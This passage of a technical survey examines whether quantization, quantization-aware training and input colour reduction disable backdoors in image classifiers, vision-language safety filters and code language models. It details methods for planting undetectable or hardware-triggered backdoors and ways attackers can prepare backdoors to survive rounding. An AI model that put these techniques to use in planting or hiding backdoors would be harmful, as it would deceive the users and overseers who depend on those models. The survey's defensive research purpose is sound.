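Random weight errors damage the margins on clean inputs as well as on triggered ones. If the network is more confident about triggered images than about clean ones, which seems likely for an easily learned patch, rounding will ruin clean accuracy before it disables the backdoor. Probably the best theoretical argument for QAT is that training on clean data can restore the margins on clean inputs without specifically restoring those on triggered inputs, so the user can round the weights much more coarsely without losing clean accuracy.

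An attacker can also try to make the training steps useless. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* shows how to convert any network of on-off units into an equivalent one that gradient descent can't change. The attacker combines three copies of the network with a final unit that takes their majority vote. Changing any single weight slightly can affect at most one copy, so the output stays the same and every gradient is zero. This construction doesn't protect against rounding, because rounding changes all the weights at once and breaks all three identical copies in the same way. The straight-through estimator might also supply gradients where the true ones are zero.

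### A key that shifts every phase by half a cycle

The same paper describes a backdoor that consists entirely of carefully chosen random numbers. It targets *random Fourier features*, a method in which the first layer has random weights that training never changes. Each unit $j$ in that layer computes

$$\phi_j(x)=\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_j,x\rangle+\theta_j)\big)$$

where $g_j$ is a list of weights drawn from the standard normal distribution, $\theta_j$ is a random offset between 0 and 1, and $\langle g_j,x\rangle$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The quantity in the inner brackets is the *phase*, measured in cycles. Training sets only the second layer's weights $w_j$, and the label is the sign of $\sum_j w_j\phi_j(x)$.

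The attacker picks a secret key $\kappa$ and draws every $g_j$ so that $\langle g_j,\kappa\rangle$ is very close to a whole number plus one half. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds $\kappa$ to the input. Every phase then shifts by half a cycle, plus some whole cycles that make no difference, and every cosine changes sign:

$$\phi_j(x+\kappa)\approx-\phi_j(x)$$

The sum therefore changes sign too, and so does the label, unless the sum was almost zero. No part of the network checks for a trigger. The only trace of the backdoor is that the weights form narrow bands along one secret direction instead of a smooth bell curve. Finding that direction is believed to be infeasible, because an efficient method would also solve lattice problems on which much of modern cryptography relies.

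Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this backdoor with ordinary Python libraries. Their main test network had 64 inputs, 1,200 random features and a key with 10 non-zero entries. It classified 68.8% of clean inputs correctly, against 68.4% for a network without the backdoor. The real key flipped 86.9% of labels, and a random fake key flipped 48.9%. The real key did not flip every label because the sampling allowed each phase to miss the half cycle by up to 0.1. Reducing this tolerance to 0.001 raised the flip rate to between 99.8% and 99.9%. Collins and colleagues could not distinguish the backdoored networks from clean ones with any of six statistical tests, but they warn that networks this small provide no evidence about cryptographic security.

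If the fake keys were the same length as the real one, the fake-key result implies that an outsider could flip a given input's label about half the time by adding a random shift, and could try again after a failure. Bogdanov and colleagues also note that people without the key can efficiently find better adversarial inputs for this construction than the key provides. The key's advantage is that one fixed shift works on almost every input.

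### What rounding does to the phases

The following calculation is the author's own and comes from neither paper. Rounding with step $s$ gives each weight an error spread evenly between $-s/2$ and $s/2$, which has a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{12}$. When the attacker adds the key, these errors combine into a phase error with standard deviation

$$\sigma=\frac{s\,\lVert\kappa\rVert}{\sqrt{12}}$$

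where $\lVert\kappa\rVert$ is the length of the key. The phase now shifts by half a cycle plus this error. Averaged over the errors, the flipped cosine shrinks by a factor of

$$r=e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2}$$

The result depends heavily on the length of the key. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, a key with $k$ non-zero entries has length $2\sqrt k$, and Collins and colleagues follow the same rule. A key of length 8 therefore has 16 non-zero entries with a typical size of 2. The largest weight sets the rounding step. In a network the size of the one Collins and colleagues built, the largest of the 76,800 first-layer weights should be about 4.5.

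| Bits | Step | Phase error in cycles | Share of the effect left, $r$ | Expected flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.035 | 0.08 | 88% | 84% |
| 7 | 0.071 | 0.16 | 58% | 70% |
| 6 | 0.145 | 0.34 | 11% | 53% |
| 4 | 0.643 | 1.48 | almost none | 50% |

The calculated flip rates are based on the assumption that the network's sums before and after adding the key behave like two normally distributed numbers with correlation $-r$. Such numbers have opposite signs with probability $1-\arccos(r)/\pi$. Collins and colleagues measured ten flip rates in one sweep with the loose sampling tolerance. When the same formula is applied to that tolerance instead of rounding errors, it comes within about four percentage points of nine of these rates and underestimates the tenth by eight points.

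8-bit weights therefore barely weaken this backdoor, while 4-bit weights make the secret key no more effective than a random shift. Half the labels still flip, but anyone could achieve that without the key. Rounding weakens longer keys more because $\sigma$ grows with length. With 40 non-zero entries, the most that Collins and colleagues tried, 8-bit rounding would leave about 72% of the effect.

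Rounding a finished network to 4 bits scrambles the phases of clean inputs just as badly, because an ordinary input with 64 entries of typical size 1 also has length 8. The user therefore has to round the first layer and then retrain the second layer on the rounded features. Unlike the second layer of a network rounded after training, the retrained layer can adapt to the clean data, but it can't restore the key, because the first layer no longer shifts in step.

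An attacker who expects the rounding can get around it by rounding first. They draw a list of weights, round it to the grid, and keep it only if the *rounded* weights shift by nearly half a cycle when the key is added. With a tolerance of 0.1, about a fifth of draws pass at both 4 and 8 bits. The attacker also has to know the grid, but this isn't difficult when the largest weight determines it.

The attacker loses the proof of undetectability, because it covers normally distributed weights, not weights selected on a grid. A careless attacker might set each non-zero entry of the key to $1/(2s)$ and make the level numbers at those positions add up to an odd number in every unit. The key would then shift every phase by exactly half a cycle, but anyone could detect the backdoor by solving linear equations modulo 2 to find the positions. The search would be much harder if some units broke the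 pattern. A secure version for grids may well exist, since the older lattice problem behind this construction already uses whole numbers.

None of this is possible if the user draws the first layer's random numbers, because the attacker must control them and can't do so by poisoning the training data.

### A strong signal under noise

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, plant a backdoor called Sparse Backdoor in already trained image classifiers. They change only the fully connected layers at the end of the network, in which every unit takes all the outputs of the previous layer as input.

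The attacker first picks a few of the features that enter these layers, and optimises a faint pattern, at most 24 levels out of 255 per pixel, that raises those features in any image. The raised features define a secret direction $u$ of length 1. In each fully connected layer, the attacker selects some units and changes the list of weights $w$ of each one to

$$\tilde w = w+\eta+\xi u$$

The random number $\xi$ makes the unit respond to the secret direction. Units with a large positive $\xi$ carry the signal to the next layer, where the attacker repeats the procedure with a new direction. In the last layer, the attacker assigns the largest $\xi$ to the target label. The term $\eta$ is random noise added to every weight of the unit only to hide the signal. Distinguishing the resulting network from one with noise alone is as hard as *sparse PCA*, the problem of finding a faint pattern that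 involves only a few of many noisy variables.

Choudhary and colleagues tested a small convolutional network (ConvNet), ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). They also fine-tuned the fully connected layers on a few hundred clean images for 20 passes.

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy before and after the attack | Attack success rate | Attack success rate after fine-tuning |
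|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% → 74.1% | 99.5% | over 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% → 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5% → 97.3% | 99.6% | over 99% |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1% → 85.2% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% → 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9% → 95.5% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7% → 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% → 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
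| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0% → 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

The attack worked best on the Vision Transformer, where it also reduced accuracy the least. It lowered the accuracy of the other two networks by 6 to 9 percentage points, whereas noise alone lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points. These losses undermine the claim of undetectability, because anybody who knew that the ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 should score about 87% could test it, see 78% and become suspicious. The proof applies in the limit of very wide layers, and these layers evidently aren't wide enough.

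One pass of fine-tuning on the clean images raised the ConvNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.1% to 79.1%, almost its original level, but the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time. Someone who applies QAT to a downloaded network and checks only its clean accuracy could therefore wrongly conclude that the backdoor is gone.

Rounding the weights to 8 bits probably does little to weaken the backdoor. Because $u$ has length 1, the rounding error along it has a standard deviation of about $0.29s$. If the largest weight in a unit is four times the standard deviation of its weights, this error is about 1% of that standard deviation at 8 bits and 16% at 4 bits. Choudhary and colleagues make the signal $\xi$ at least comparable to the deliberate noise $\eta$, so a signal that survives that noise should also survive the 8-bit rounding error, unless the attacker chose extremely faint noise.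 At 4 bits the outcome is much less clear. The attacker could strengthen the signal, but the proof only holds while the signal is below a certain multiple of the noise, and larger changes to the weights would presumably reduce clean accuracy more.

### A cancellation to ten decimal places

The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues makes two different images give nearly the same output. It needs far more numerical precision because the first layer's random matrix $A$ has to cancel the secret pattern $z$.

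In one experiment they planted such patterns in matrices with 100 columns, then ran three search algorithms that didn't know the secret. The table compares the length of $Az$ for the planted pattern with the best length any algorithm found. The last two columns are the author's own estimates of what rounding $A$ would do to the planted pattern. These estimates assume weights with a standard deviation of 0.1, which fits the reported values, and a maximum of 0.35.

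| Rows in $A$ | With the key | Best without the key | With the key, 8-bit weights | With the key, 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.6\times10^{-10}$ | 0.03 | 0.025 | 0.46 |
| 20 | $2.6\times10^{-10}$ | 0.09 | 0.036 | 0.65 |
| 30 | $3.3\times10^{-10}$ | 0.13 | 0.044 | 0.79 |

Rounding to 8 bits makes the gap more than a hundred million times larger and removes nearly all of the attacker's advantage. At 4 bits, an attacker using the key does worse than someone searching without it. Even storing the weights in 32-bit floating point would raise the smallest gap to roughly $8\times10^{-8}$, about 500 times the planted value.

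However, the main theorem does not cover gaps this small. For a matrix that turns $n$ inputs into $m$ outputs, the backdoor is *statistically* undetectable (even unlimited computing power would hardly help to find it) only if the gap is at least about $2^{-n/m}$ of what a random pattern gives. In Bogdanov and colleagues' demonstration on small pictures of clothing, the matrix turns 784 pixels into 256 outputs, so $n/m$ is about 3 and the smallest permitted gap is about one eighth. The error from 8-bit rounding is only about one hundredth on the same scale, so this milder backdoor would survive. Ignoring constant factors in the theorem, 8-bit rounding error exceeds the smallest permitted gap only when the first layer has at least about seven times as many inputs as outputs. But the milder backdoor is much less useful to the attacker, because other people can find gaps that are not so much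 larger.

As with the phase backdoor, an attacker who knows the grid can build the matrix from values on it. For the 100-column matrix at 8 bits, about one random row in 900 cancels the pattern exactly after rounding. The attacker can redraw each row until it does, which takes almost no time. The resulting gap is zero, smaller than any the original backdoor achieved, but the existing proof doesn't show that such a matrix would be undetectable.

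Rounding the activations removes the attacker's special advantage by letting anyone find two different images with identical outputs. In the same small example with 8-bit pixels, the step for the first layer's outputs would be about 4, while changing one pixel by one level moves each output by only about 0.1, so rounding erases most such changes.

### When the machine is the trigger

The smallest numerical differences that anyone has used to make a backdoor come from the hardware. The result of a floating-point sum can depend on the order of the terms, and different graphics processors (GPUs) add in different orders. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a calculation whose exact answer is 1 comes out as 0.99999994 on one Nvidia GPU and 0.99999905 on another.

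Their attack makes a chosen image get different labels on different GPUs. The attacker first fine-tunes the network until the image has almost no margin, with its two highest logits nearly tied. The attacker then generates many slightly different versions of the network, by reordering weights in a way that makes no mathematical difference or by flipping five bits in the weights, until the two GPUs give the image different labels. The image needs no trigger. A company might test the network on a cheap GPU, see the correct label, and then get the wrong one from the more powerful GPU that runs the product.

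The attack succeeded in at least 94% of attempts on pairs of GPUs whose arithmetic differed, and the median network kept 99.8% of its original performance. It works for only a few images at a time and succeeds less often as the attacker adds more.

Möller and colleagues measured input noise in *units in the last place*, the distance between neighbouring floating-point numbers, and found that the backdoor withstood about 1,000 of these units before failing rapidly. For a 32-bit value just below 1, 1,000 units is a change of 0.00006, or about one sixty-fifth of the distance between two 8-bit pixel levels. Rounding an image to a grid coarser than its own would usually change it by much more.

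Lower precision helps the defender only if the attacker didn't plan for it. Möller and colleagues took networks with backdoors built for 32-bit arithmetic and ran them in mixed precision, which does part of the calculation with 16-bit numbers. The backdoor still worked in about 25% of cases for the Vision Transformer, 20% for EfficientNet and 10% for ResNet-18. When they built the backdoor for 16-bit arithmetic, it worked almost 100% of the time. Lower precision also makes results differ more between machines, and the attacker can exploit those larger differences.

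Fine-tuning is far more effective. A single training step on clean data reduced the success rate to 6.0% for the Vision Transformer, 0.3% for ResNet-18 and zero for EfficientNet. The margin argument explains this result. The image sits almost exactly on the boundary between two labels, so nearly any change to the weights moves it clearly to one side. QAT changes the weights much more than one training step does, so it should remove these backdoors too. The two GPUs would then give the image the same label, though that label could still be wrong.

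Integer arithmetic removes the cause, because integers give the same sum in any order as long as the total fits in the available bits. So in the integer scheme of Jacob and colleagues, described earlier, two machines that follow the same rounding rules produce identical outputs, which leaves the attacker no difference to exploit. Networks that store their weights at low precision but still calculate in floating point don't have this protection.

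## Experiments that round a finished model or its inputs

The margin argument implies that a backdoor triggered by a visible patch will survive 8-bit rounding of the weights, and that 4-bit rounding might disable it. Several groups have tested this by building a backdoored network, rounding it, and measuring clean accuracy and attack success again. Their results agree at 8 bits but conflict at 4 bits, most likely because some of the networks were trained with 4-bit rounding while they learned the backdoor.

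### Patch backdoors in convolutional networks

In *Qu-ANTI-zation*, Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021) mainly studied backdoors that quantization activates, but they also rounded ordinary backdoored networks for comparison. They took convolutional networks trained on clean images and retrained them on data in which 20% of the examples had a white square in the bottom right corner. The square measured 4 by 4 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 8 by 8 on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

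*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* describes almost the same experiment, with the same patches, the same proportion of poisoned data and Hong and colleagues' quantization code. The important difference is that the attacker also rounds the network to 8 and 4 bits during the poisoned training, and includes the rounded copies' errors on clean and triggered images in the loss. The network therefore learns the backdoor at each of these precisions.

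Each cell in the table below gives clean accuracy and then attack success rate, in percent. The last column comes from the second experiment and the others from the first.

| Dataset | Network | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits, attacker prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 83.8 / 96.2 | 83.7 / 96.1 | 72.7 / 88.3 | 83.4 / 97.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 91.7 / 98.3 | 91.5 / 97.5 | 75.4 / 34.9 | 90.9 / 99.9 |
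| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 88.9 / 97.7 | 70.8 / 99.5 | 15.2 / 94.3 | 85.7 / 83.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | VGG16 | 40.3 / 99.6 | 40.2 / 99.6 | 29.5 / 95.9 | 38.7 / 99.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 55.8 / 99.4 | 55.6 / 99.4 | 45.2 / 4.2 | 53.1 / 99.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 39.9 / 98.9 | 39.0 / 97.9 | 1.9 / 0.0 | 12.2 / 97.9 |

At 8 bits, every backdoor kept a success rate of at least 96%. The only large change was in one backdoored MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, which lost 18 percentage points of accuracy on clean inputs. A MobileNetV2 without a backdoor lost 0.1 points under the same rounding, so a user who expected a loss that small might have become suspicious.

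Rounding to 4 bits greatly weakened ordinary backdoors in Hong and colleagues' ResNet-18 experiments, although they write that such backdoors persist "consistently" at that precision. On Tiny ImageNet, rounding cut attack success from 99.4% to 4.2%, while clean accuracy fell only from 55.8% to 45.2%. On CIFAR-10, attack success fell to 34.9%, and up to 10 points of what remained come from images that belong to the target class anyway. These results are the best evidence that rounding a finished network can remove a learned backdoor. They also go against the expectation, based on the margin argument, that rounding would ruin clean accuracy first.

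An attacker can easily prevent this, as the last column shows. With rounding in the attacker's loss, the backdoor in ResNet-18 worked more than 99% of the time at 4 bits on both datasets. The prepared networks were also more accurate at 4 bits than the unprepared ones, so a user who chose the 4-bit model with the best clean accuracy would get the one whose backdoor still works.

It is unclear why the unprepared ResNet-18 lost its backdoor. Retraining an already accurate network may move most weights only slightly, and 4-bit rounding would then send many of them to the same levels as in the clean network. But VGG16 went through the same retraining and kept a success rate of 88% or more, so this explanation can't be complete.

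Results also vary between networks of the same type. Hong and colleagues made 40 backdoored copies of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, from different random seeds. Quantization changed their attack success by 7 to 12 percentage points, averaging about 9.6. Even for the prepared AlexNet in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, attack success fell from 94.9% to 78.5% at 4 bits on CIFAR-10. Partial weakening of this kind is fairly common, but it is not much of a defence if the backdoor still works on three images out of four.

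A user who runs QAT on poisoned data also puts rounding into the loss, which the prepared attacker would otherwise have to do.

### Pandey and Ye's ResNet-18 tests

Pandey and Ye trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs (GTSRB), with a 3 by 3 white patch on 10% of the training images. They then rounded each network in two ways. The cells again give clean accuracy and attack success rate.

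| Dataset | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.8 / 99.8 | 90.8 / 99.8 | 52.7 / 91.0 |
| GTSRB | 96.0 / 99.4 | 96.0 / 99.4 | 95.6 / 99.3 |

The 8-bit results probably come from networks with hardly any rounding. Pandey and Ye used PyTorch's `quantize_dynamic` function, which by default converts fully connected and recurrent layers but leaves convolutions in floating point. ResNet-18's only fully connected layer is its last, which holds about 5,000 of the network's 11 million weights on CIFAR-10 and about 22,000 on GTSRB. That would explain why all four 8-bit figures match the full-precision ones to the last digit.

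Pandey and Ye's conclusion that patch backdoors survive 8-bit rounding still looks right, because backdoors survived in Hong and colleagues' experiments, where the code rounds the convolutions too. But Pandey and Ye's own 8-bit figures add almost nothing to the evidence.

The 4-bit test rounded all the convolutional and fully connected weights, with a separate step size for each output channel. It also badly damaged the CIFAR-10 classifier, which makes the 91% attack success rate hard to interpret. A badly damaged network may give the target label to many images with or without the trigger, which would raise the attack success rate even if the backdoor had stopped working.

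Clean accuracy limits how far this can explain the result. At 52.7% accuracy, the network mislabels 47.3% of the test images. Even if every one of those errors were the target label, it would go to at most

$$\frac{47.3}{90}\approx 53\%$$

of the clean images from the other nine classes, which make up 90% of the test set. With the trigger, the share is at least

$$\frac{91.0-10}{90}= 90\%$$

because images that already belong to the target class can account for at most 10 of the 91 points. The patch therefore raised the share by at least 37 percentage points, and the backdoor really did survive.

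The same calculation gives a different result for Hong and colleagues' unprepared MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, which had 15.2% accuracy and 94.3% attack success at 4 bits. With that many errors, the model could have given the target label to up to 94% of clean images from other classes. The share with the trigger could be as low as 94%, so the trigger might have had no effect. Papers could settle such cases by reporting how often clean images from other classes get the target label, but they usually report only attack success.

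A user would never deploy a CIFAR-10 classifier with 52.7% accuracy, and Hong and colleagues cite a more careful rounding method that reaches 93% at 4 bits. Pandey and Ye's traffic-sign result is therefore more useful. Their 4-bit network lost 0.4 points of accuracy, which many users would accept, and the backdoor's success rate fell by 0.1 points.

At 4 bits on CIFAR-10, Hong and colleagues' ResNet-18 lost most of its backdoor, while Pandey and Ye's kept most of its backdoor and lost more accuracy. The experiments differ in the patch, the amount of poison and the training schedule, and each group reports a single figure for its network. With so few networks, it's impossible to tell which of these differences matters. A defender can't assume that 4-bit rounding will have the effect it had on Hong and colleagues' network.

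### Transformers and language models

Pandey and Ye note that they did not test *vision transformers*, which cut an image into patches and let every patch influence every other, whereas convolutional networks scan the image with small filters. Some indirect evidence comes from *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, in which an attacker inserts the backdoor by choosing how to round each weight. The attack was less effective at 8 bits than at 4, because finer rounding leaves less room to adjust the weights. The exceptions were a vision transformer and BERT, a language model, where the attack reached nearly 100% success at 8 bits without hurting normal performance.

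In that attack the rounding creates the backdoor, so the result can't show how often an ordinary backdoor survives rounding. It does show that a vision transformer with 8-bit weights can hold a working backdoor, so any protection that 8-bit rounding provides would have to come from disrupting the particular weights the attacker chose.

*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* tests other kinds of compression on language models. These include *pruning*, which sets the smallest weights to zero, and *low-rank approximation*, which replaces a table of weights with an approximation that needs fewer numbers. The attacker in these experiments trains RoBERTa and Phi-2 to answer questions about a passage of text, but to give a chosen answer whenever the question contains a trigger word.

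| Model | Compression | Clean accuracy before and after | Attack success before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 10% of weights pruned | 78.2% → 78.6% | 99.9% → 99.9% |
| Phi-2 | 40% of weights pruned | 91.0% → 86.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Phi-2 | rank cut from 2,560 to 1,500 | 91.5% → 92.0% | 100% → 100% |

These attackers also prepared for compression by including it in the loss. Rounding to 4 bits sets many small weights to zero, much as pruning does, but it changes the large ones too. It is therefore plausible that backdoors in language models would survive rounding, but the experiments did not test this.

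The most direct evidence on large transformers is from *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026). They planted backdoors in *vision-language models* by editing the weights directly. These models take an image and a text prompt and produce text or a rating. They then rounded six of the backdoored models to 8 and to 4 bits with a standard library and tested each on 50 samples. The six were two versions each of the image-safety filters ShieldGemma 2 and QwenGuard, and one each of PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, which they used to read text in images. They measured attack success and *clean agreement*, the share of clean inputs on which the backdoored model gives the same answer as the unedited model rounded in the same way.

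The backdoor survived in three of the twelve tests. One version of ShieldGemma 2 kept 100% attack success and at least 98% clean agreement at both precisions. PaliGemma kept 96% attack success at 4 bits, though its clean agreement fell to 74%.

Most of the other tests left the model unusable. At 8 bits, both versions of QwenGuard produced malformed output on nearly every clean input, and Qwen2-VL matched its unedited version only 2% of the time. At 4 bits, one version of ShieldGemma 2 labelled every image safe, so the attacker got the desired result without a trigger. Qwen2-VL at 4 bits no longer produced the attacker's text, but the trigger still corrupted every answer.

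Most of the results in Dabholkar and colleagues' paper support their conclusion that quantization either leaves the backdoor intact or destroys the model's usefulness, but two tests don't. One version of QwenGuard at 4 bits had 0% attack success and 98% clean agreement, and one version of ShieldGemma 2 at 8 bits had 3% and 89%. The samples are small, and zero successes in 50 attempts would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Even so, rounding evidently can remove a planted backdoor without destroying the model's usefulness.

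The user can't predict when rounding will repair a model. The QwenGuard version that 4-bit rounding repaired gave no usable answers at 8 bits. Since the unedited models worked at both precisions, Dabholkar and colleagues attribute the failure to the edited weights. A likely mechanism is the outlier problem described earlier. In the library they used, the 4-bit format gives each small block of weights its own scale, while the 8-bit format shares one scale across a whole row. An oversized weight could therefore do more damage at 8 bits than at 4. An attacker who knew this could probably keep the edited weights small enough to avoid the problem.

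### Scanning a quantized model for backdoors

A user who doubts that rounding removed a backdoor might scan the rounded model for one. Pandey and Ye's study was mainly about such scans, and they report that 8-bit quantization reduced the detection rate to zero for all five scanners they tried. They also cite a 2024 evaluation by Hua Ma and colleagues in which four defences performed worse on quantized models.

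The fall in the detection rate from 20% to 0% is a weaker result than it sounds, because it reflects one scanner on two networks. Of the five scanners, only Neural Cleanse found the backdoors in the two full-precision networks. It missed both at 8 bits, and at 4 bits it found the one in the traffic-sign network but not the one in the damaged CIFAR-10 network.

At least three of the other scanners had little chance of success at any precision. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for a group of poisoned examples that stand out from the rest of the data. STRIP checks incoming images for a trigger by blending them with other images and seeing whether the label stays the same. But Pandey and Ye's published procedure gives every scanner the model and a set of clean images, which contain no poisoned examples or triggers. Pandey and Ye also report no tests on models without a backdoor,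 so their results can't show how often any scanner raises a false alarm.

For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network give that label to any image. A backdoored label should need a much smaller pattern than the others, since the attacker has already built in a shortcut. The search minimises a loss with one part that is large when the images don't get the label and another that grows with the size of the pattern.

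On the full-precision CIFAR-10 network, the pattern for the attacker's label had a size of 215.6, against a median of 282.1 across all labels. The difference was large enough to set off the alarm, but the real patch covers only nine pixels, so the search probably didn't find anything close to it. On the 8-bit network, the patterns for all ten labels had a size of exactly 27.9.

Pandey and Ye suggest that the search gets stuck because rounding the weights breaks the loss into flat areas and jumps. This is unlikely, because Neural Cleanse adjusts the image and keeps the weights fixed. If the weights are 0.181 and 0.272 instead of 0.212 and 0.25, the output still varies smoothly with the image. Rounding the activations can create flat areas, but ten independent searches are unlikely to all get stuck at the same size. The same search also succeeded on the traffic-sign network with 4-bit weights,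 which are much coarser.

A missing gradient explains the figures better. PyTorch's quantized layers are meant for running models rather than training them, and they don't pass gradients back to the layers before them. The search would then get no gradient from the part of the loss that depends on the label, only from the part that shrinks the pattern. That part is the same for every label, so all ten patterns would shrink in the same way and end up the same size. Pandey and Ye's 4-bit networks don't have this problem because they store rounded values but calculate in ordinary floating point.

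If this is right, the software causes the failure, and it is easy to fix. The user can copy the 8-bit weights into an ordinary floating-point network, which computes nearly the same function and has gradients, and scan that network. Pandey and Ye instead recommend scanning the model before quantizing it. This is sensible for ordinary backdoors, but it could miss one that stays dormant until quantization, so a careful user would scan both versions.

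### Reducing the colour depth of the input

The user can also round the input before the network receives it, by reducing each image's *colour depth*, the number of bits per colour value. This erases changes far smaller than the rounding step, except the rare ones that cross a boundary between levels. But a pattern that changes many pixels by a few of the original 256 levels can survive, even when the changes are smaller than the step and too faint for people to notice.

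Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *I2I Backdoor*, tested reducing colour depth as a defence for networks that remove noise from images or enlarge them. The trigger is a faint pattern spread over the whole image, and it makes the network output an unrelated picture. The attack stayed highly effective as they lowered the colour depth. Compressing the input images harmed the network's normal output more than it harmed the attack.

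These networks produce images instead of labels, so the result may not carry over exactly to classifiers, but there is reason to expect something similar. Suppose a pattern brightens a region by 3 levels out of 255, and the user rounds to 16 levels, which are 17 apart. If the pixel values are evenly spread, about 3 in 17 pixels cross a rounding boundary and each of those changes by 17, so the average change is still 3. Rounding makes the pattern rougher, but a network that adds up evidence over thousands of pixels can still detect it.

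With one attack, reducing the colour depth could even make things worse. Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, use reduced colour depth itself as the trigger. To activate the backdoor, the attacker converts each 8-bit colour value $x$ to $d$ bits:

$$T(x)=\frac{255}{2^d-1}\cdot\text{round}\left(\frac{x}{255}\,(2^d-1)\right)$$

They normally use $d=5$, which leaves 32 levels about 8.2 apart. They then apply *dithering*, an old printing technique that passes each pixel's rounding error to its neighbours, so that a mixture of two available levels looks like the colour in between.

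People can barely see the trigger. In a test with 40 participants who had learned how the attack works, 49.4% of the judgements about which images carried the trigger were wrong, about the same as guessing. On four datasets, when every triggered image was meant to get the same label, the attack succeeded 99.8% to 99.99% of the time, and the network's clean accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of a normal network's.

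The attack requires control over training. Wang and colleagues add training images with other small, misleading changes, so that the network learns to respond to the colour pattern and ignore the other changes. The attack works well up to $d=6$ but weakens at $d=7$, where rounding moves each value by at most about one level. They say this difference is too small for the network to learn reliably. Hand-built triggers don't have this limit, since the signature checker of Ngo and colleagues reads single-level changes without error.

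Rounding every input to 5 bits doesn't remove this trigger. The triggered image is already on the 5-bit grid, so rounding doesn't change it. The rounded clean image still differs from the triggered one because the trigger uses dithering, so the theorem about identical inputs doesn't apply. For example, in an area where every pixel has the value 102, the nearest 5-bit levels are 99 and 107. Simple rounding changes every pixel to 99, while dithering changes about 60% of them to 99 and 40% to 107.

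A 4-bit filter does better in some places. Its levels are multiples of 17, so 99 and 107 both become 102, and the dithering disappears from that area. But the trigger turns an area with the value 110 into a mixture of 107 and 115, which the filter changes to 102 and 119, so the pattern survives there with more contrast.

The filter also gives clean images fewer colours, which may be part of the trigger the network learned. If the network responds mainly to the missing colours, the filter could activate the backdoor on every image, but clean images should be safe if it responds mainly to the speckled texture of the dithering. The user can check by measuring clean accuracy with the filter in place. A sudden drop, with one label appearing far too often, would be a strong sign of a backdoor like this one.

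Other defences look more promising against this trigger. Wang and colleagues explain that their attack evades STRIP because blending a triggered image with another destroys the colour pattern. Random noise or a slight resizing of the image might destroy it too. They also suggest checking the colour depth of incoming images, which is simple because a 5-bit image has at most 32 values in each colour channel and most photographs have many more.

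## Experiments and theory on training at low precision

Rounding a finished network shifts every weight at once and gives the network no chance to adapt. QAT lets the network adapt during training, but a backdoor might adapt too. No published experiment appears to test this directly by training one architecture on the same triggered data at full precision and with QAT, then comparing the attack success rates. Nor does anyone seem to have compared QAT with ordinary fine-tuning as a way to clean a backdoored model. Pandey and Ye still listed QAT as untested in December 2025. Related experiments and some theory suggest that QAT won't stop a network from learning a visible trigger.

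### The nearest experiments

In *On the Robustness of Neural Networks Quantization against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that poisoned data from existing attacks often had little effect on quantized models. In *Capturing the Effects of Quantization on Trojans in Code LLMs*, Hussain, Alipour and colleagues (2025) report that the 2024 study covered both QAT and post-training quantization, and that the attacks weakened most at low bit-widths.

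The study measured how far the poison lowered ordinary test accuracy, not whether a trigger worked, so QAT's apparent advantage may not extend to backdoors. Attacks on accuracy usually tune each poisoned example to the details of a full-precision network, which would explain why they transfer badly. A white patch with a false label needs no such tuning. When Lu and colleagues designed new poison with quantization in mind, it was more effective in several set-ups, by up to 90%.

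Hussain and colleagues used a real trigger when fine-tuning two 7-billion-parameter language models, Llama-2 and Code Llama, to turn questions into database queries. Half of the training examples began with the trigger, an odd eight-word phrase, and ended with a command to delete the table. They trained the models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns small extra matrices that add to them.

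Their main test loaded the fine-tuned models at different precisions.

| Model | Attack success at full precision | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 26.5% | 27.8% | 23.7% |
| Code Llama | 78.5% | 76.5% | 56.5% |

Code Llama's fall at 4 bits probably overstates how much the lower precision weakened the backdoor. In one run, the model produced the delete command without the trigger for about 33% of questions at full and 8-bit precision, and for about 20% at 4 bits. If those figures come from the same run as the table, the trigger added about 45 percentage points at full precision and 36 at 4 bits. More than half of the fall would then be due to the model producing the delete command less often in general.

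In a second test, which is closer to low-precision training, Hussain and colleagues rounded the frozen weights before fine-tuning, then ran the fine-tuned model at full precision. For Llama-2, attack success was highest with 8-bit training and lowest with 4-bit training. For Code Llama, it was highest with full-precision training and lower by similar amounts with 8-bit and 4-bit training.

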